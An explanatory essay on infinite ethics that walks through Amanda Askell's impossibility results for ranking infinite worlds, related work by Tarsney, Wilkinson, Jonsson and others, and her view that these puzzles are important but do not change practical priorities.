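# Amanda Askell on infinite ethics and practical priorities

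## How infinite populations break the ranking of outcomes

Infinite ethics is the study of how to judge outcomes and actions if the world contains infinitely many beings whose lives matter. Nearly every moral theory gives some weight to how well people fare and to how many people an action helps or harms. These can be added up in a finite world, but the arithmetic fails with infinitely many people, and principles that agree in every finite case begin to contradict one another. The economist Frank Ramsey encountered a version of the problem in 1928, when he asked how much a society with an endless future should save, and philosophers took it up in the 1970s.

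In her New York University doctoral thesis, *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, Amanda Askell (2018) argued that four principles most people would readily accept leave most pairs of infinite worlds unranked. In *Amanda Askell on tackling the ethics of infinity* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, host Robert Wiblin asked her what any of this should change about what people work on. She answered that she liked to think "it doesn't mean too much", because she considered the puzzles important but not urgent to solve.

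### Why the population might be infinite

The subject matters only if an infinite population is possible, and physics does not rule one out. In standard cosmology, space that is flat or negatively curved (an "open" universe) is infinite unless it has an unusual topology that joins it up with itself, like the left and right edges of the screen in some old arcade games. Askell relied on data from the WMAP and Planck satellites, which put the curvature of the observable universe at or very near zero. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), which combines a large survey of cosmic structure with the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, gives a curvature parameter of 0.0021 with an error of 0.0011, where zero means flat and a positive number means open. This favours an open universe by just under two standard errors, but is still consistent with a flat one. *Stress-testing the spatially flat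 Universe* (2026) notes that the result points the opposite way from an earlier hint, in Planck data taken alone, of a closed universe, which would be finite. These measurements do not settle whether space is infinite, since a large enough finite universe would also look flat. But if space is infinite, and any sufficiently large region has some fixed chance of containing living beings, we should expect infinitely many of them.

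Askell puts more weight on eternal inflation. Inflation is the theory that the very early universe briefly expanded exponentially. It explains why the background radiation looks so alike in opposite directions of the sky, although on the older Big Bang model those regions had never been in contact. In typical versions of the theory, inflation never stops everywhere at once. Pockets of ordinary space keep forming, but the space between them expands too fast for them to fill it, so the number of pockets is infinite. Askell quotes the philosophers Cian Dorr and Frank Arntzenius, who write that the life-friendly pockets "will typically contain infinitely many agents each". She thinks the problem arises even for someone who only suspects that the world is infinite.

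### Infinity plus two

Suppose there are infinitely many people, each with a welfare of 1. Their total welfare is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. If someone raises two of these people to 2, the total is still infinite, because infinity plus 2 is infinity. The same would be true if she helped a million people, or harmed a million. So if one outcome is better than another only when it contains a greater total, no finite change makes the world better or worse, and no action is better than any other. Nick Bostrom calls this conclusion infinitarian paralysis. If the world also contains infinite misery, totals can't be compared at all, because infinity minus infinity has no definite value.

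The philosopher Krister Segerberg illustrated the problem with a firm that will exist for ever and wants only profit. One policy earns it 1 a year, and another earns it 1,000,000 a year. Both totals are infinite, so by the rule of totals the policies are equally good, yet even someone who is not "an ideal board member" would choose the second.

Askell proposes that we stop comparing totals. On her view, helping two people makes the world better because those two are better off and nobody is worse off. This is the Pareto principle: if two worlds contain the same people, and some are better off in the first and none are worse off, the first world is better. In a finite world, an improvement of this kind always raises the total too, so the two rules agree about it. In an infinite world they can disagree. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, she imagines infinitely many people at welfare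 1, half of whom are then lowered to 0. Infinitely many people have lost everything that made their lives good, but the total is still infinite. She thinks a theory on which this makes the world no worse is not a good ethical theory, and she would "happily ditch that sum principle". It is hard to disagree, since comparing totals was attractive because it tracked how people fare, and in this case it doesn't.

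In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) objects that standard summation has only one positive infinity for every case. He uses the hyperreal numbers instead, in which 2 + 2 + 2 + … is exactly twice 1 + 1 + 1 + …. Askell does not think the ranking problem comes from how we conceive of infinity. Such methods add things up in a sequence, and people, unlike moments of time, have no natural order.

### The same pattern, with everyone better off

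Pareto removes the paralysis, but it conflicts with fairness. It seems fair to say that two worlds are equally good if they have the same pattern of welfare and differ only in who has which level. For example, a world with Ann at 3 and Bob at 1 is as good as one with Bob at 3 and Ann at 1. Joel Hamkins and Barbara Montero found a case where this principle and Pareto cannot both be right. In their example, there is one person at every whole-number level of welfare (…, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …), and then everyone's welfare rises by 1. The person at −1 moves to 0, the person at 0 moves to 1, and so on. Everyone has gained, so by Pareto the new world is better. But it still has exactly one person at every whole number, so by the fairness principle the two worlds are equally good.

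Hamkins and Montero compare outcomes by their overall pattern of values. They imagine a football team with infinitely many players, each wearing the number that matches his talent. Training improves every player by one point, so each can pass his shirt to the player just below and the team needs no new shirts. They think the team is therefore no better, since a better team would need new shirts. Askell draws the opposite conclusion because every player is better after training. If everyone would prefer to be in one world over another, that is a strong reason to think it better, whatever the pattern. Her reading seems more natural if people are what we care about.

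Most writers on the subject also kept Pareto and limited fairness to swaps among finitely many people. Askell thinks this version is too weak, because a ranking can satisfy it and still count some people's welfare for less because of when they live. She proposes applying fairness to comparisons between worlds rather than to individual worlds. If going from one world to another is an improvement, then the same change with different people in the same roles is also an improvement. Hamkins and Montero's world is consistent with this principle, since raising everyone in it by 1 is an improvement no matter who is at which number.

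### Four axioms and a circle

This idea of fairness supplies two of the four axioms in her main result. The first, the permutation principle, is that for any pair of worlds there is another pair in which the people are reshuffled, so that each person takes over somebody else's role in both worlds. The reshuffled pair is a qualitative duplicate of the original, meaning that it differs only in which particular people fill the roles. The second axiom is that "at least as good as" depends only on qualitative facts, so it holds between two worlds exactly when it holds between their duplicates. Askell says the ranking should not depend on whether a man in those worlds is Barack Obama or somebody just like him in every respect. The other two axioms are Pareto and transitivity (if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z).

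Suppose an infinite population is divided into three infinite groups, A, B and C, and everyone's welfare is either 0 or 1.

| World | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| w2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| w3, duplicate of w1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| w4, duplicate of w2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The upper pair becomes the lower pair if each member of A is matched with one member of C and the two swap roles in both worlds. The members of B keep their roles.

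Suppose that w1 is at least as good as w2. Then w3 is at least as good as w4, because the lower pair duplicates the upper one. Groups A and C fare the same in w2 and w3, but everyone in B has 1 in w2 and 0 in w3, so by Pareto w2 is better than w3. W4 is also better than w1, since again only B differs, with 1 in w4 and 0 in w1. So w1 is at least as good as w2, which is better than w3, which is at least as good as w4, which is better than w1. By transitivity w1 is better than itself, which is impossible, so w1 is not at least as good as w2.

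The reverse ranking, on which w2 is at least as good as w1, also fails. Two of the three groups do well in w2, but the number of groups doesn't matter because A and B together can be matched one to one with C. If we split C into two infinite halves, C1 and C2, and list the groups in the order A, B, C1, C2, then w1 = (0, 0, 1, 1) and w2 = (1, 1, 0, 0). We then swap the roles of the members of A and B together with those of C1, and leave C2 unchanged. The duplicate of w1 is w5 = (1, 1, 0, 1), and the duplicate of w2 is w6 = (0, 0, 1, 0). If w2 is at least as good as w1, then w6 is at least as good as w5. But w1 is better than w6 by Pareto, because only C2 differs, and w5 is better than w2 for the same reason, so the ranking is again circular.

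So neither world is at least as good as the other. This makes them incomparable rather than equally good, because if they were equally good, each would be at least as good as the other. Askell stresses that this is not a matter of ignorance, since we know everything relevant about these worlds and they still have no ranking.

Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, credit Askell with the result and prove it in a few lines, also using only the welfare levels 0 and 1. They then work out the most complete ranking that the axioms permit when those are the only levels. It can compare two worlds if only finitely many people gain, or only finitely many lose, in going from one to the other. If infinitely many gain and infinitely many lose, no ranking that obeys the axioms can compare the two worlds.

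How often does that happen? Askell suggests thinking of two players who toss coins for ever, each winning a round when her own coin lands heads and the other's lands tails. It would be astonishing if one of them won only finitely many rounds. For two infinite worlds with the same people to be comparable, by Pareto or its modest extensions, something just as astonishing has to be true of them. That makes incomparability the normal case among all pairs of infinite worlds. (The outcomes of somebody's actual choice are not a random pair, so this alone tells us little about any given decision.)

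The result also applies to worlds that have no inhabitants in common, even when one can seem obviously better. Askell describes two endless chains of islands with four people on each. In Clement, three of every four people are happy. In Stormy, which has entirely different inhabitants, only one in four is. Stormy still has infinitely many happy people, enough to fill every happy role in a copy of Clement with some left over. If Stormy's inhabitants move into such a copy, with the happy roles going only to people who were happy in Stormy and the leftover happy people taking sad roles, some of them are worse off and none are better off. Stormy is therefore better than the copy of Clement. Likewise, a matching copy of Stormy, filled with Clement's inhabitants, is better than Clement. Assuming that Clement is at least as good as Stormy then produces the same circular ranking as before.

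### What it would cost to drop an axiom

Restoring a ranking requires giving something up. Without transitivity the circles are no longer contradictions, but a person whose options form a circle has no best option, and Askell sees little to tell her except that all of them are permissible or that none are. Larry Temkin has defended circles of this kind by arguing that different considerations can govern different comparisons. Askell answers that if that were so here, each step would still look right after we had seen the circle. But once we see that Stormy's people would be worse off in a copy of Clement, we stop believing that the arrangement of happy people across the islands mattered.

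Some people object to the permutation principle on metaphysical grounds. If nobody could have had different parents, then Bill Clinton could not have played the role of his own father, and some reshuffled worlds are impossible. Askell replies that we rank such worlds anyway. Suppose John is happy in one world and miserable in another. Learning that he has different parents in the second would not make anyone doubt that the first is better. A weaker principle that allows only metaphysically possible reshufflings also produces plenty of incomparability. A ranking could instead depend on who in particular exists, for example by counting only Obama's happiness, but Askell can find no ranking of this kind that isn't arbitrary or unfair.

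The most serious disagreement is over Pareto, which treats people as the value locations, the things over which we add up the value of a world. We could instead use times, or regions of space and time. In a finite world, this choice doesn't change the total. Suppose two people spend two hours in a room. Together they have 4 units of welfare in the first hour and 6 in the second, and each person gets 5 over the two hours. The sum is 10 whether we add by person or by hour.

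James Cain showed in 1995 that in an infinite world, adding up happiness by moments and adding it up by people can give opposite results. In his example, infinitely many immortal people are scattered through space, all of them happy. A sphere of suffering one foot across appears and grows by a foot every year, and anyone it reaches is unhappy from then on. At any given moment there are finitely many people inside the sphere and infinitely many happy people outside, so if we add up by moments, the world is infinitely good. But each person has a finite stretch of happiness and then an eternity of misery, so if we add up by people, it is infinitely bad. If a sphere of happiness grows among miserable people instead, both results reverse. Someone who counts by moments therefore has to prefer the first world, in which everyone ends up suffering forever.

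The example also works with short lives, as Jonsson (2021) shows in *Infinite Utility*. One person is born in each period and lives for two periods, a bad one and then a better one: −2 and 4 for the first person, −8 and 16 for the second, −32 and 64 for the third, and so on. Everybody's life is good on the whole (2, 8, 32, …). Yet the total for every period is negative (−2, −4, −16, …), because the young person's misery outweighs the older person's happiness. Jonsson takes this to be decisive against counting by times. Askell grants that theories that add up over regions of space and time do best at producing a ranking, but she does not think the ranking is based on the right thing.

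Wiblin had a different doubt about Pareto, which he does not find very intuitive. He thinks of the world as containing scattered experiences, and finds it strange to give weight to grouping some of them under the name "Rob". Askell sympathizes with this view but thinks it makes matters worse, because experiences have even less structure than people do. We can at least say that the same person exists in two worlds and is better off in one of them. It is much less clear that my current experience is the same experience as another I might have been having. Without such links, most worlds contain just infinitely many good experiences and infinitely many bad ones, and we have no way to rank them. In an example from her thesis, infinitely many people each live for a single good day in one world, and the same people each live for 100,000 equally good days in another. Both worlds contain only an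 infinite supply of good days, so someone who counts only experiences has no basis for distinguishing them. And if experiences do keep their identity from world to world, one can state a Pareto principle for experiences and run the reshuffling argument on them, which produces even more incomparability.

Jonsson tries to take account of people and still put the locations of value in order. His locations are people at times, such as "the person born in period 5", whoever that turns out to be. These come in a sequence, so a world whose inhabitants fare 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, … can be better than one whose inhabitants fare 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, …, even if the two have nobody in common. Askell holds that pair to be incomparable. Jonsson's view conflicts with ordinary Pareto, as he shows with a case adapted from Askell's thesis. A freezer holds infinitely many fertilised eggs, which someone can thaw in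 any order, and living conditions alternate between 1 and 2 for ever. A different order of thawing can leave one person better off and nobody worse off. For Jonsson this changes nothing of value, since the person born in each period fares exactly as before. He thinks Pareto gives the strange verdict here, because the order of thawing should not matter while conditions stay the same. But a reader who accepted Pareto out of concern for particular people will probably not be persuaded, since a particular person could have had a better life without making anyone else worse off. His model also allows only one birth at each fixed date, and he leaves messier populations for later work.

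Askell could not say which axiom she would give up. She told Wiblin that she might be inclined to reject Pareto if avoiding incomparability were all that mattered, but she really dislikes that result, and her thesis defends all four axioms. Keeping all four means accepting that some outcomes cannot be ranked, and people must still decide what to do when they face such outcomes.

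## Why Askell would leave most priorities unchanged

Askell mostly advises decision-makers to keep their current priorities. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, she said that infinite ethics "doesn't mean too much" for priorities, and the reasons she gave at several points together form an argument.

### Important but not urgent

Askell first argues that the puzzles matter. When Wiblin imagined listeners complaining that the two of them had lost the plot, she had some sympathy, but replied that infinite worlds expose a conflict between principles we rely on everywhere. People who give up Pareto because of an infinite world may have to give it up in finite cases too, which could greatly change their views about what is right. Askell also compares ethical theories with theories in physics. If a theory breaks down in a world that the laws of physics allow, something is wrong with it, even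 if we are confident that our own world is different. Her results moved her slightly away from consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make actions right or wrong.

Askell treats infinite ethics like a serious flaw in a scientific theory, which is worth sorting out eventually but which most people can leave aside in the meantime, and she doubts that people should be "pouring all of their time into it". She also considers urgency when choosing her own research. Academics tend to drift towards interesting puzzles, she told Wiblin, when they should also ask how soon anyone needs the answer.

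Askell does allow one small change. If important questions remain unsolved, anything that lets people return to them later is worth a bit more than we would otherwise have thought, so we should keep research on them possible and avoid commitments that would shut it off. We also shouldn't act as if one moral theory were definitely true, given how many plausible principles turn out to conflict. Askell thinks that was good advice anyway, and that the impossibility results strengthen it.

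The claim that the answer can wait is the weak point. It is true only if no big decision in the near future depends on the answer, and in the interview Askell mostly asserts this rather than arguing for it.

### Her parallel advice on cluelessness

Earlier in the interview, Askell had said something similar about cluelessness, the problem that we can't foresee most of the long-run effects of our actions. If you save a pregnant woman's life, her child might become a murderous dictator or save millions of people. Askell is inclined to let these possibilities cancel out, since we have no more reason to expect one than the other. The philosopher Hilary Greaves has drawn attention to harder cases. A very large donation to a poor country will probably push its economy and population in some consistent direction, and with enough investigation we might learn whether that direction is good or bad.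 Not knowing which it is doesn't make the two equally likely. Some philosophers respond by replacing a single probability with a range, such as 0.5 to 0.7, but then they need a theory of how to make decisions with ranges. Askell is more hopeful that our evidence supports definite estimates, and she regards cluelessness as more a practical problem than one of principle.

Askell advises gathering information. Researchers have run many trials of insecticide-treated bed nets, so we know fairly well how much good they do. Suppose a new way of fighting malaria might do almost no good or a great deal. Even if we expect it to do less good than the nets, it could be better to fund, because we would learn whether to keep funding it.

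She doesn't think this solves cluelessness, because the future is too chaotic. Wiblin then asked about the common fallback of trying to make the collapse of civilisation less likely. She was sympathetic, and said it makes sense to protect people living now and in the near future because nobody will solve these problems "if you don't have people who can work on them".

That last point also applies to infinite ethics, but the advice about information applies less well. Someone who knew every consequence of her actions would no longer be clueless, but she could still face two incomparable worlds, since on Askell's account they stay incomparable however much we know about them. Later researchers might find a good reason to reject one of the axioms, or a sensible way to act without a ranking, but trials of interventions such as bed nets will not help them do so.

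Askell also called research on cluelessness important but not necessarily urgent. She then qualified this by saying that a neat solution to the abstract problem might give practical work a much better foundation, for instance by helping people measure the value of information. The same could be true of infinite ethics, which is a reason not to put the subject off for too long.

### What she said about AI

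Later, when they discussed careers, Wiblin asked Askell which research questions were most urgent. She named the ethics and policy of new technology, with AI policy as her main example, and said it would be good to have more people working on it right away. She called the question of how to choose between causes "somewhat urgent". She was already moving her own research into AI. Elsewhere in the interview, she said she had been "reluctantly convinced" of the importance of reducing existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent collapse.

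Askell thinks the problem of infinite ethics can wait but the risks of AI can't. A fair inference is that infinite ethics must not hold up work on those risks, though she made the two points in separate parts of the conversation and did not explicitly draw that conclusion.

Askell's career also moved from infinite ethics to practical work. By April 2019, she was a research scientist in ethics and policy at OpenAI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's speaker profile, *Amanda Askell*. In a conversation included in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, she called her thesis topic "one of the most fascinating questions I've ever encountered in philosophy", but said she wanted to see if she could have an impact on the world and that AI was starting to look like a big deal. She now leads the team that shapes the character of Anthropic's Claude models. She told Valentine (2026),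 in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, that she chose this work for "the possibility that it makes AI go well".

### Fifty patients

The strongest objection to Askell's practical advice comes from the last chapter of her own thesis, where she asks what is permissible for someone who doesn't know whether the world is infinite.

Askell imagines a person who can either cure 50 sick people, raising each from a welfare of 0 to 1, or leave them sick. The person has a credence (the probability someone gives to a claim) of 0.9 that the world is finite and only the 50 are at stake, and 0.1 that it is infinite. If it is infinite, the choice also changes who will live in the future and how well. Each option is then better for a different infinite group, so the two outcomes are incomparable. It seems obvious that the person should cure the 50.

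Askell then introduces a principle called No Infinite Risks. Under it, an action is wrong if it has some chance of making infinitely many people worse off than the alternative would, by at least some fixed amount, and the alternative has no chance of doing the same. This holds even if the action would help some finite number of people. The table adds the 50 patients to the four reshuffled worlds that produced a circle earlier. Groups A, B and C are infinite.

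| Action | 50 patients (finite world, 0.9) | Group A (infinite world, 0.1) | Group B (infinite world, 0.1) | Group C (infinite world, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cure 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The 50 benefit from the cure in the infinite world too, but finite numbers don't count under No Infinite Risks, so the table omits them there. The second pair of actions is the same as the first, except that the members of A and C swap roles.

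Suppose that Cure 1 is right and Leave 1 is wrong when those are the only options. If the options are instead Leave 1 and Cure 2, groups A and C fare the same either way, but everyone in B has 1 under Leave 1 and 0 under Cure 2. By No Infinite Risks, Cure 2 is therefore wrong, even though it would cure the patients. If the options are Cure 2 and Leave 2, Cure 2 is right, because this choice duplicates the original one. If the options are Leave 2 and Cure 1, again only B fares differently, and it does better under Leave 2, so Cure 1 is wrong. Cure 1 therefore beats Leave 1, which beats Cure 2, which beats Leave 2, which beats Cure 1.

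Askell rules out such circles with a version of transitivity for permissible actions. As she words it, if A is right and B is wrong when they are the only options, and B is right and C is wrong when those are the only options, then A is permissible when the only alternative is C. A circle of four doesn't quite contradict this, since Cure 1 and Cure 2 could both be permissible when they are the only options. To get a contradiction, we have to add that C is wrong when the alternative is A. This is a natural addition if there is more moral reason to do A than B, and more to do B than C.

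So if we keep her principles, we can't say that curing the patients is right and leaving them sick is wrong. Judging actions by something other than their outcomes doesn't help, because the same circle would follow if we said that we have a duty to cure the patients, or that only a callous person would leave them. We could also replace the cure with sparing 50 happy people from torture. Askell writes that if torture becomes permissible merely because the world might be infinite, we have reached "a kind of moral nihilism".

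No Infinite Risks looks like the easiest principle to give up. Askell defends it by imagining that someone is planning a mass shooting and that you can stop him only by stealing the key to his gun cabinet. Even people who think it is usually wrong to steal to bring about a better outcome would say that you should take the key. If finite stakes can override a duty, she argues, the chance of preventing harm to infinitely many people should too. But the example shows only that a serious danger can override a duty. No Infinite Risks is much stronger, because it applies even if the chance of infinite harm is one in a trillion and the alternative is certain to save a billion lives. That is fanaticism, letting a tiny probability of infinite value outweigh any finite value, and Askell told Wiblin that fanaticism seems bad to her. Limiting the principle to substantial probabilities would help someone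 who is almost certain that her actions have only finite effects, but the patients' circle would remain, since a one in ten chance is not tiny.

### Two ways of ignoring infinity

Wiblin suggested putting on "infinity goggles", which means ignoring the possibility that the world is infinite and doing whatever is best if it is finite. Askell replied with a choice between helping and not helping a man called Bob. Helping will certainly raise his welfare by 1, but if the world is infinite, not helping him will make infinitely many other people better off. Someone wearing the goggles helps Bob and gives no weight to everyone else. For anyone who finds that acceptable, she added a version in which not helping Bob has a chance of rescuing infinitely many people from hell.

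Here the two infinite outcomes can be compared, and one is far better. So perhaps we should ignore only the outcomes that are incomparable. This works for the first pair of actions in the patients case, where we ignore the infinite outcomes and choose based on the 50. In the interview, Askell objects that we might end up ignoring everything, because for each action there may be another whose outcome is incomparable with its own in at least one possible state of the world.

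We could try to avoid this by ignoring a possibility only when the two actions we are comparing would have incomparable outcomes under it. A case from the thesis shows the problem with this approach.

| Action | 50 patients (finite world, 0.9) | Group A (infinite world, 0.1) | Group B (infinite world, 0.1) | Group C (infinite world, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
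| R | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

(The thesis lists 0 for the patients under Q. This must be a slip, since the argument works only if they do better under Q than under R.) If the world is infinite, P and Q are incomparable, so we look only at the patients and choose P. Q and R are also incomparable if the world is infinite, so we choose Q. But between P and R, the only infinite group that differs is B, which does better under R. Here we can't ignore the infinite world, and by No Infinite Risks we must choose R. So P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, which, with only three actions, contradicts transitivity exactly as Askell words it.

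### How far the puzzle extends

Askell does not claim to have shown that every real decision is like this. She sketches a modest generalisation for someone who thinks there is some chance of an incomparable pair of infinite outcomes, and that the other possibilities are finite in number and involve only finite effects. She leaves open what happens if one action is better for infinitely many people in some possibilities and the alternative is better for infinitely many people in others.

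Most of us are probably in that messier position. Askell says in the same part of the thesis that for almost any two actions, a reasonable person will give some credence to infinite benefits from each. But No Infinite Risks applies only if one action has no chance of leaving infinitely many people worse off. So for most people it would not apply, and the circle would not arise.

Without the circle, we still need a reason to cure the patients. Askell considers a rule that adds up how much better each possible person can expect to fare under one action than under the other. If infinitely many people can expect to gain and infinitely many to lose, the sum can go to plus or minus infinity depending on the order in which we count them, so the rule gives no answer. It would also be odd if adding more far-fetched possibilities made it right to cure the sick.

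### The thesis and the podcast answer

Askell ends the chapter by warning against treating these results as "little more than abstract puzzles". She writes that the possibility of an infinite world "clearly has a profound effect on ethics". She submitted the thesis in May 2018, and four months later 80,000 Hours published the interview in which she said she hoped the subject didn't mean too much.

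The two statements are compatible if the effect is on moral theory and the advice is about what to work on this year. Similarly, a physicist can believe that two of her best theories conflict and still trust both when she builds a bridge. But the patients case is about what to do. If it is permissible to leave the patients sick, it is hard to see why it would be wrong to ignore AI policy, or to spend one's whole career on infinite ethics.

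Calling the puzzles "not urgent" doesn't avoid the difficulty, because it still ranks actions by implying that we will do more good if we work on something else now and return to them later. Keeping research options open involves a ranking too, since it assumes that a future with people who can study the problem is better than one without them. These choices also affect who will exist in the distant future, and if their effects are infinite, they raise the same problem as the choice about the patients.

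Askell could give a good reply, though this is a reconstruction and not something she says. Her argument shows that five claims can't all be true: that the patients should be cured, that No Infinite Risks holds, that permissibility is transitive, that we can reshuffle the people affected, and that duplicate choices deserve the same verdict. It doesn't show which of the five is false. Most of us are far more confident that the patients should be cured than we are of any abstract principle. So we can cure the patients, conclude that one of the principles is wrong, and leave philosophers to find out which.

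This requires us to doubt at least one of the principles, and we can roughly estimate how much. If five claims can't all be true, the probabilities we give to each of them being false must add up to at least 1. Suppose we are 99% sure that the patients should be cured. The other four probabilities must then add up to at least 0.99, so we can't be much more than 75% sure of each of the four principles. If we are 95% sure of each of the other three, we must give at least an 84% chance to No Infinite Risks being false. That seems reasonable, given how extreme the principle is. It would also let Askell keep both statements, since an argument that forces us to give up such an attractive principle has a profound effect on ethics, even if we would cure the patients either way.

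But the reply is only as strong as our confidence in the particular verdict. Almost everyone is sure that we should cure 50 people if doing so requires no sacrifice, but far fewer are sure that reducing existential risk should come before fighting global poverty. Askell says she reached that view "kicking and screaming", and she notes that much of the case for it depends on disputed claims about the value of future people. We can't tell someone who doubts that ranking that it is more certain than the axioms.

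## Judging an action by the part of the world it affects

Someone who cures a patient changes a few things and leaves the rest of the universe as it was. If the changes are finite, perhaps we can compare actions by their changes alone, even if the rest of the universe is infinite. That would give Askell's practical advice the support it needs, since ordinary comparisons would still hold in an infinite world.

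Askell grants in her thesis that we can judge an action by the part of the world it affects if the causal effects of our actions are finite. To compare two actions, we take the difference between how well each person fares under one and under the other. With finite effects, only finitely many of these differences are nonzero, so they have a definite sum and we can rank all the outcomes.

But she doubts that the effects run out. She quotes Frank Arntzenius, who points out that in a relativistic world with an infinite future, our sphere of influence is infinite on the most natural understanding. If you cure some sick people, a few of them will have different children than they would have had otherwise. Those children will have children of their own, until the whole future population is different. If that future never ends, the cure affects infinitely many people. By adding up the differences,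 we could still conclude that it is wrong to cure the patients in a way that needlessly harms 50 of their descendants, but we might not be able to conclude that curing them is better than leaving them sick.

### Adding up the differences

*Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson, 2023), later a chapter of the Oxford University Press volume *Essays on longtermism* (2025), develops this defence furthest. Tarsney and Wilkinson ask whether an infinite future undermines longtermism, the view that the value of our actions depends mainly on their effects on the far future. They begin with a principle called Sum of Differences, which compares two outcomes by subtracting the second's value from the first's at each value location and adding up the results. The first outcome is better if the sum is positive or grows without limit, and the two are equally good if the sum is zero. A person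 who doesn't exist in one of the outcomes counts as having 0 there.

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Everyone after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both totals are infinite, but the differences add up to −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, so the first outcome is better. Pareto alone can't rank this pair, because person 1 does worse in the first outcome.

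The principle applies only if the sum doesn't depend on the order of addition, so it doesn't rank two outcomes if infinitely many people gain 1 and infinitely many lose 1. This limit makes the principle easy to accept. Of the proposals for extending additive theories to infinite worlds, Tarsney and Wilkinson know of only three that conflict with the principle, and all three give up Pareto for every kind of value location.

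When the changes are finite, the dispute over value locations also matters much less, because the differences add up to the same total whether we add by person or by hour. Cain's sphere of suffering gave opposite results under the two methods only because its effects never ended.

Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, considered a similar defence, which judges an act by how good its consequences are and ignores how good the world is as a whole. He objected that we would then have to do good even when it doesn't make the world better. Sum of Differences avoids this objection because it ranks whole worlds, and the first world in the table is better than the second. The objection works only if a better world must have a greater total, which is the assumption that led to paralysis. Sum of Differences doesn't answer his other objection, that we can't be certain our influence is finite.

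The essay *Eternal Futures and Finite Agency* raises a different objection: if the future exists in the same way as the present, how can any part of it be "affectable"? But the principle only compares what the future would contain if we did one thing with what it would contain if we did another, which doesn't require anyone to alter a future that already exists.

### Effects nobody can foresee

We never choose between outcomes directly, since we don't know exactly what our actions will lead to, so Tarsney and Wilkinson extend the principle to probabilities. For each possible person and each level of welfare, we ask how much more likely that person is to have that level under one action than under the other. We multiply this difference by the level of welfare, then add up the results across all levels and possible people. Again, the total must not depend on the order in which we add them.

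Here is a version of their example in which the result depends on a fair coin.

| Action | Coin | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Heads | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| First | Tails | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Heads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Tails | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Under the first action, person 1 is certain to get 2, person 2 has an even chance of 2 or nothing, and person 3 gets nothing, so their expected total is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. Under the second, it is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Everyone else has an even chance of 1 or 0 whichever action we choose, so we can leave them out of the comparison, and the first action is better.

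They drop out even though the choice affects every one of them. If the coin lands heads, taking the first action gives infinitely many people a welfare of 1 that they would otherwise have lacked, and if it lands tails, it deprives them of it. One of the two actions will turn out to be infinitely better, but we have no idea which. The choice has infinite effects but only finite predictable effects, meaning differences an action makes to the probabilities we should assign.

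Tarsney and Wilkinson think our real situation is roughly like this. The effects of our actions can't travel faster than light, and the universe seems to be heading for heat death, a state with no usable energy left for life as we know it. The part of the future we can influence therefore has finite room for such life. But on some versions of the standard cosmological model, random fluctuations continue forever after the heat death. Very occasionally they produce a conscious brain (a "Boltzmann brain") or even a galaxy, and over infinite time there would be infinitely many of both. Tiny changes in gravity or electric fields could alter which brains form and when, so what you do today might affect infinitely many of them. Yet you have no evidence that any of your options makes a happy brain more likely at a particular place and time. The probabilities are the same whatever you do, so the brains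 drop out of the comparison, just as the people in the last column did.

Of the ways in which our actions might have infinite effects, Tarsney and Wilkinson think this one is by far the closest to established physics. (They add that we may have reason to reject any version of the model that implies infinitely many such brains.)

Boltzmann brains present the easiest form of cluelessness, because nothing suggests that the effects lean either way. In Greaves's harder cases, we suspect that the effects lean one way but don't know which.

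But the cancelling has to be exact. Bostrom thinks this about infinite scenarios in general, which would have to balance "down to the nineteenth decimal place and beyond". A tiny imbalance makes only a tiny difference in a finite world, but if an action improves the prospects of infinitely many people by a trillionth of a unit each, the sum is infinite. The sum is finite only if the improvements shrink fast enough from one person to the next, like 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, and Tarsney and Wilkinson think real effects are unlikely to shrink this way. Bostrom's worry is more serious for scenarios about which people have hunches, such as a god who rewards certain conduct, than for random fluctuations after the heat death, because it is hard to imagine what a hunch about those fluctuations would be based on.

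The cancelling also depends on what makes someone the same person in two outcomes. Suppose that nobody could have had different parents. Saving a woman's life then makes each of her possible descendants more likely to exist, and may make people who would have lived in their place less likely to exist. If humanity ends by the heat death, the sums stay finite. But if her family could continue for ever, infinitely many possible people might have better prospects and infinitely many others worse ones, even though we couldn't foresee whether the future as a whole would go better. This difficulty doesn't arise if the value locations are positions in space and time, since their identity doesn't depend on parentage. Tarsney and Wilkinson list the identity of locations among the unresolved questions their conclusion depends on.

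Even where the cancelling works, it only tells us what to do given our evidence, and doesn't rank the actual outcomes. In *Chaos, add infinitum*, Wilkinson notes that because the universe is chaotic, we typically can't say which of two actions will turn out better in the long run. If the effects spread to infinitely many people, with infinitely many gaining and infinitely many losing, there may be no fact about which action turned out better. That seems tolerable for deciding what to work on, since we have to go by our evidence anyway.

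### Where the defence stops

Some infinite effects would be predictable. In Lee Smolin's speculative cosmological theory, universes give rise to new universes, and perhaps our descendants could learn to create them deliberately. Or they might build computers that carry out infinitely many steps in a finite time, and use them to simulate infinitely many minds. None of this is established physics, but Tarsney and Wilkinson don't think we can give it a probability of zero.

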